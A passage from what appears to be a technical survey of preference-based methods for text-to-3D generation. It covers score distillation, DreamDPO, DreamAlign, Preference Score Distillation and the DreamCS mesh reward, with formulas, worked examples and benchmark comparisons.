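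Annotators also judge only what they can see. Watching a mesh rotate on a screen doesn't test whether it would stand on its own, and *SAM 3D* lists physical stability and contact between objects among the things its model has not learned to reason about. Preference data from annotators would therefore not replace DSO's simulator.

PostMesh's score is as repeatable as a simulator's and covers more properties, but someone must choose the properties and their weights. Kwon acknowledges that artists want different things and that no single standard exists. Training on an incomplete score can also teach the model shortcuts. Before the score included the number of faces, the model learned to leave faces out.

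PostMesh's rule for dropping pairs could also help with the other kinds of label. In DSO, a stable object beats an unstable one even if it looks less like the photo. Developers could sample new pairs during training and discard those in which the stable object is a worse match for the photo, so that an object with an added base would no longer count as a winner.

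## Pairwise comparison while one 3D object is being optimised

DSO, SAM 3D and PostMesh train a generator that produces each new object quickly. Score distillation is slower but can work without 3D training data. It starts from a rough 3D object and adjusts it, often for hours, until the object's rendered views are likely under an image diffusion model. The image model can stay frozen, so a preference loss here changes the object rather than a generator.

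### How score distillation moves an object

DreamFusion, a text-to-3D system from 2022, introduced score distillation. The object is often a neural radiance field (NeRF), a small network that gives the colour and density at every point in space. In this section $\theta$ stands for the object's parameters, and $\phi$ marks the frozen image model. One step goes as follows:

1. Pick a random camera position and render the object, which gives an image $x_0$.
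2. Add random noise $\epsilon$ at noise level $t$ to get a noisy image $x_t$.
3. Have the image model predict the noise from $x_t$ and the prompt $c$.
4. Adjust the object according to the difference between the predicted and the added noise.

The gradient for the last step is

$$\nabla_\theta L_{\text{SDS}} = \mathbb{E}\left[w(t)\,\big(\epsilon_\phi(x_t,t,c)-\epsilon\big)\,\frac{\partial x_0}{\partial \theta}\right]$$

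where $w(t)$ is a weight and the last factor describes how each pixel depends on the object's parameters. The formula leaves out the derivative of the image model itself, so no gradient has to pass back through that large network.

In the earlier example, a pixel of 0.5 with noise of 1 and $\alpha_t = 0.8$ gives a mixture of 1.0. If the model predicts a noise of 0.7, the difference is −0.3, and a step against the gradient raises the pixel's value. This is because removing the predicted noise from the mixture gives a one-step estimate of the clean pixel, $(1.0 - 0.6 \times 0.7)/0.8 = 0.725$, which is above 0.5. Each step moves the rendered view towards this estimate.

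### DreamReward and the gradient of a reward model

DreamReward, from 2024, was an early way to bring human preferences into this process. Its developers collected human judgements of rendered 3D objects and used them to fine-tune ImageReward into a new reward model, Reward3D, which looks at four views at once. Leng, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Score Distillation*, write the resulting update as

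$$\mathbb{E}\left[w(t)\left(\epsilon_\phi(x_t,t,c) - \lambda_r \frac{\partial r(\hat x_0, c)}{\partial x_0} - \epsilon\right)\frac{\partial x_0}{\partial \theta}\right]$$

Here $\hat x_0$ is the one-step estimate, $r$ is its Reward3D score, and $\lambda_r$ sets the strength of the reward. The extra term moves every pixel in the direction that raises the score.

Optimising a 3D object with a reward model's gradients requires those gradients to be reliable, and a model can rank outputs correctly without having reliable gradients. Leng and colleagues attribute visible artefacts in DreamReward's objects to its use of reward gradients at high noise levels, where one-step estimates are too poor to score reliably.

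### DreamDPO: two noisy versions of one view

DreamDPO (Zhou et al., ICML 2025) uses only the ranking. At each step it renders one view and makes two noisy versions of it, using different noise samples at the same noise level. The image model makes a one-step estimate from each version, and a judge, HPSv2 by default, compares the two estimates.

Let $\Delta = \epsilon_\phi(x_t,t,c) - \epsilon$ be the difference that score distillation uses, with $w$ and $l$ for winner and loser. DreamDPO's basic update is

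$$\mathbb{E}\left[w(t)\,\big(\Delta^w - \Delta^l\big)\,\frac{\partial x_0}{\partial \theta}\right]$$

Suppose the second version of the pixel has noise of −1, so the mixture is −0.2. If the model predicts −0.9, then $\Delta$ is 0.1 and the estimated clean pixel is 0.425. If the first version wins, the update uses $-0.3 - 0.1 = -0.4$, which raises the pixel. If the second wins, the update uses +0.4, which lowers it. The pixel moves in the direction from the loser's estimate to the winner's, and its current value of 0.5 doesn't affect the result.

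This becomes a problem when the scores are nearly equal. The choice of winner is then close to a coin toss, so the update is sometimes −0.4 and sometimes +0.4, and the average is zero. The object jitters but goes nowhere. Zhou and colleagues therefore switch off the loser's part when the scores differ by less than a threshold of 0.001:

$$\text{update} \propto \begin{cases}\Delta^w & \text{if the score gap is below } 0.001\\ \Delta^w - \Delta^l & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

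With HPSv2 scores of 0.2751 and 0.2747, only the winner counts, and the update is −0.3 or 0.1. These average −0.1, which is what ordinary score distillation would give for the same two samples of noise. (The printed formula omits the subtraction of the noise in the first case, probably by mistake.)

In tests on single images, smaller thresholds gave more detail, but a threshold of zero produced chaotic gradients. The final method applies the full guidance scale to the winner's prediction and a scale of 1 to the loser's, so some pull towards the prompt remains even when both parts are active.

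### How far DreamDPO departs from DPO

Unlike DPO, DreamDPO does not fit an implicit reward to the judges' choices. Its winner and loser are the same picture with different noise, and it discards both after one step. The threshold works more like dropping ties from a preference dataset. It does not replace DPO's logistic weight, because it acts on close pairs whether or not anything has been learned.

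Zhou and colleagues start from a loss that is the difference between two denoising errors. As printed, the loss has a leading minus sign that would push the object away from the winner, but the gradient they use has the correct sign.

Leng and colleagues try to reconnect DreamDPO with DPO. They start from a reward objective whose reference distribution consists of noisy copies of the current rendering. Following DPO's steps from there gives DreamDPO's update multiplied by an extra logistic weight. But they have to drop the reference terms and treat the frozen image model as the ideal model that people's preferences would produce. This second step assumes that the problem DPO is meant to solve is already solved, so the connection is more an analogy than a derivation.

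DreamDPO also keeps the separate judge that DPO removes and runs it at every step, but the judge can be anything that ranks two images. In one demonstration, the multimodal model QwenVL answered yes-or-no questions about each estimate, such as "Is the leaf shouting?", and the score was the number of yes answers. Zhou and colleagues used this to correct the number of objects and their attributes. For "A dancing elephant", they treated an elephant standing on the ground as the losing case, and the optimised elephant lifted a leg. They show these results only as pictures.

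### DreamDPO's results

The main test used 110 prompts from GPTEval3D, a text-to-3D benchmark, and compared DreamDPO with 13 other methods. DreamDPO's image model was MVDream, which generates several matching views of an object at once. Each object took about two hours on one GPU.

DreamDPO's ImageReward score, averaged over 120 views of each object, was −0.35, compared with −0.58 for ordinary score distillation with MVDream. GPT-4V, a multimodal model, also compared objects in pairs, and the benchmark converted its choices into Elo ratings. DreamDPO's overall rating was 1,203, against 1,098 for MVDream and 1,179 for Latent-NeRF, the best competitor, which correspond to win rates of about 65% and 54% for DreamDPO. For the plausibility of the 3D shape, DreamDPO led MVDream by only 24 points, or a win rate of about 54%.

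The preprint reports no study with human raters. Two later teams included DreamDPO in theirs, although both were testing methods of their own.

### DreamAlign: an adapter trained on ranked 3D objects

*DreamAlign* (Liu, Ma and Fang, 2025) separates preference learning from the optimisation of the object. It first trains the image model on human rankings, with a loss much closer to DPO, then uses that model to build objects.

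Their dataset, HP3D, starts from Cap3D, a collection of captioned 3D objects. The team selected 10,000 varied objects and kept 376 whose captions fitted well (the paper's introduction gives 367). The multimodal model LLaVA wrote two or three new captions for each, with the same subject but different attributes, and a multi-view diffusion model generated images from them. Ten computer-vision researchers scored the images from 0 to 7, considering their match with the text, consistency between views and aesthetic quality. After ranking and filtering, HP3D had about 1,300 entries.

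Direct 3D preference optimisation (D-3DPO) is the Diffusion-DPO loss applied to four views of the winner and four of the loser. Liu and colleagues trained only a LoRA adapter in MVDream's attention layers, using both Pick-a-Pic and HP3D. Because Pick-a-Pic is hundreds of times larger, the results don't show how much HP3D's 3D rankings contributed.

To build an object, DreamAlign adds noise to a rendered view and compares the predictions of the adapted model and the original one:

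$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{2\sigma_t}{\alpha_t}\,\big(\epsilon_\phi - \epsilon_{\text{ref}}\big)\,\frac{\partial x_0}{\partial \theta}\right], \qquad \sigma_t = \sqrt{1-\alpha_t^2}$$

A diffusion model's noise prediction points in the direction that lowers the noisy image's log-probability. Moving the view against $\epsilon_\phi - \epsilon_{\text{ref}}$ therefore raises $\log(p_\phi/p_{\text{ref}})$, which is DPO's implicit reward without the factor $\beta$. DreamAlign first trains an implicit reward and then changes the object to increase it.

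According to the paper, this gradient replaces score distillation, but in the introduction the new loss is part of the score-distillation pipeline. If the gradient does replace score distillation, the object would never form when the adapter has changed nothing, because the two predictions would be equal. There would also be no term to keep the object near images that are likely under the original model.

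The adapted image model improved on MVDream on the team's own validation set, raising the ImageReward score from −0.25 to 0.29. The original Cap3D objects scored −0.05. Liu and colleagues give no automatic scores for finished 3D objects, relying instead on pictures and a user study in which ten computer-vision researchers judged results for 30 prompts. The raters chose DreamAlign's object as the best match with the text in 60.3% of the 300 responses and as their favourite in 68.6%. The baselines included DreamFusion, ProlificDreamer and MVDream. The raters belonged to the same profession as the people who ranked the training data, so the study provides little evidence about wider tastes.

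### Preference as a form of guidance

Preference Score Distillation (PSD) goes back to a frozen image model and fresh pairs. It borrows from classifier-free guidance, the usual technique for making diffusion models follow a prompt. The model predicts the noise with and without the prompt, and the sampler exaggerates the difference:

$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_\phi(x_t,t) + s\,\big(\epsilon_\phi(x_t,t,c) - \epsilon_\phi(x_t,t)\big)$$

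If the predictions are 0.9 without the prompt and 0.7 with it, a guidance scale $s$ of 3 gives $0.9 - 0.6 = 0.3$.

Leng and colleagues treat "people prefer this image" as one more condition, alongside the prompt. By Bayes' rule, the direction towards preferred images is the direction towards images that fit the prompt, plus the gradient of the log-probability of being preferred. They express that probability with the Bradley-Terry model and replace its rewards with DPO's log-ratios. After the approximations described above, the extra term is the difference between the noise predictions for winner and loser. The complete update is proportional to

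$$\delta_{\text{gen}} + s\,\delta_{\text{prompt}} + b\,\delta_{\text{pref}}, \qquad b = s\,\frac{\|\delta_{\text{prompt}}\|}{\|\delta_{\text{pref}}\|}\,\sigma(r_l - r_w)$$

The first two terms are ordinary score distillation with guidance. The factor $b$ ties the strength of the preference term to that of the prompt term. Since the winner always has the higher score, the logistic weight is at most 0.5, so the preference term is at most half as strong as the prompt term.

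With HPSv2.1 as the judge, this weight hardly varies. Average scores were around 0.2, and a gap of 0.02 gives a weight of 0.495. A near-tie therefore gets almost the same weight as a clear win, even though DreamDPO needed a threshold for such pairs. The printed preference term also doesn't subtract the added noise. In the pixel example, the term would be $0.7 - (-0.9) = 1.6$, which lowers the pixel, while DreamDPO's −0.4 raises it. This noise may largely average out over thousands of steps, but it makes each step noisier.

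PSD has a second component, which does use the reward model's gradients. Users of image generators often add a negative prompt that lists what to avoid, such as "blurry". PSD makes the numerical form of this prompt trainable and adjusts it to raise the reward. The gradients change the negative prompt instead of individual pixels, which is meant to avoid DreamReward's artefacts.

Leng and colleagues compared the methods on 200 prompts from Eval3D, another text-to-3D benchmark, using MVDream as the image model for every method. The last column shows how well the objects matched their prompts, based on a multimodal model's answers to prepared questions.

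| Method | Judge during optimisation | ImageReward | PickScore | Match with prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamDPO | HPSv2.1 | −0.28 | 20.48 | 75.7 |
| PSD | HPSv2.1 | 0.12 | 20.99 | 75.7 |
| DreamReward | Reward3D | 1.78 | 21.40 | 74.4 |
| PSD | Reward3D | 1.80 | 21.49 | 90.6 |

PSD leads with either judge, but the choice of judge affected the ImageReward score more than the choice of method did. This is partly because Reward3D is derived from ImageReward, so the objects in the last two rows were optimised for nearly the same measure used to score them.

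An ablation on 40 difficult prompts shows where PSD's gains come from:

| Method | HPSv2.1 | ImageReward | PickScore | Steps per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MVDream | 0.20 | −0.63 | 19.22 | 2.92 |
| DreamDPO | 0.19 | −0.70 | 19.15 | 1.45 |
| PSD without negative-prompt training | 0.20 | −0.60 | 19.28 | 1.45 |
| PSD | 0.23 | −0.25 | 19.99 | 1.19 |

The pairwise comparison alone improved ImageReward by 0.03. Training the negative prompt with a conventional reward gradient added another 0.35, which was most of the gain. Raising the learning rate for this training fourfold increased the HPSv2.1 score to 0.24 but lowered ImageReward to −0.49, a sign of over-optimisation. In a separate test on 2D images, the pairwise comparison raised ImageReward from 0.04 to 0.22, which only matched the ordinary sampler.

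DreamDPO did slightly worse than plain MVDream here, contrary to the results in the DreamDPO paper. These prompts were chosen because MVDream had its lowest PickScores on them, which should have favoured any other method.

In the user study, participants compared 30 pairs of videos for appearance, structure, match with the text and overall quality, and favoured PSD over MVDream, DreamDPO and DreamReward. The number of participants is given as 24 in the main text and 23 in the appendix.

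### Repeated faces and other faults in the shape

An object can look good in every view and still be wrong as a whole. The best-known case is the Janus problem, named after the Roman god with two faces. A generated lion may have a face at the front and another at the back, because score distillation improves each view separately and image models are trained on far more pictures of lions from the front.

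An image-based judge can reward an object for having a face on more than one side. Suppose it gives 0.29 to a view with a face and 0.26 to a view of the back of a head. A correct lion then averages 0.275 over the two views, and a lion with two faces averages 0.29. DreamDPO's judge can't detect the repetition, because both candidates at each step show the same side of the object. Reward3D scores four views together and could in principle penalise it. DreamAlign's annotators rated consistency between views, but one of its automatic measures compares neighbouring views for similarity, and an object with the same face on every side could score well on that measure.

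*DreamCS* (Zou, Xia and colleagues, 2025) tested a reward model, RewardCS, that scores the mesh directly. It was trained on over 30,000 unpaired meshes that a language model had scored and people had checked. Training pushes the internal representations of good and bad meshes apart as two groups, and also fits the individual scores. During optimisation, the method converts the object into a mesh through differentiable steps, then follows the reward's gradient as DreamReward does.

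The team added each judge to MVDream. None of these methods optimised VisionReward, an image-based score. Thirty people rated plausibility from 0 to 5, and 60 participants in a separate study identified repeated faces in objects generated from 60 prompts.

| Added to MVDream | VisionReward | 3D plausibility, rated by people | Objects with repeated faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −3.31 | 2.87 | 52% |
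| Reward3D | −3.12 | 3.15 | 44% |
| DreamDPO | −2.13 | 3.19 | 43% |
| RewardCS | −2.11 | 3.72 | 30% |
| Reward3D and RewardCS | −1.92 | 3.51 | 28% |

VisionReward scores are almost equal for DreamDPO and RewardCS, yet people found RewardCS's shapes clearly more plausible and saw fewer repeated faces. This is the clearest sign that image-based scores miss faults in the shape. Both image-based methods still had fewer repeated faces than MVDream alone, though with 60 prompts a drop from 52% to 43% is only about five objects. With DreamFusion in place of MVDream, the share of objects with repeated faces was 61% without a judge, 50% with DreamDPO and 41% with RewardCS.

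DreamReward shows a related risk. Its objects had very high ImageReward scores, but Leng and colleagues found that the objects' surfaces matched their rendered appearance at 70% of the pixels checked, against 81% for PSD. PSD still produced repeated faces with Stable Diffusion 2.1, an image model that generates one view at a time.

*RecDreamer* (2025) lists several remedies that don't involve preferences, including MVDream's joint generation of views, camera positions chosen to match the image model's tendencies, and an added term that favours differences between views. None of the preference methods replaces these. Zou and colleagues note that no established benchmark measures the fault.

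RewardCS judges geometry, describing each triangle by properties such as its area, angles and orientation, so it would miss a second face that was only painted onto a smooth surface. An image-based judge given views of several sides together could detect the painted face.
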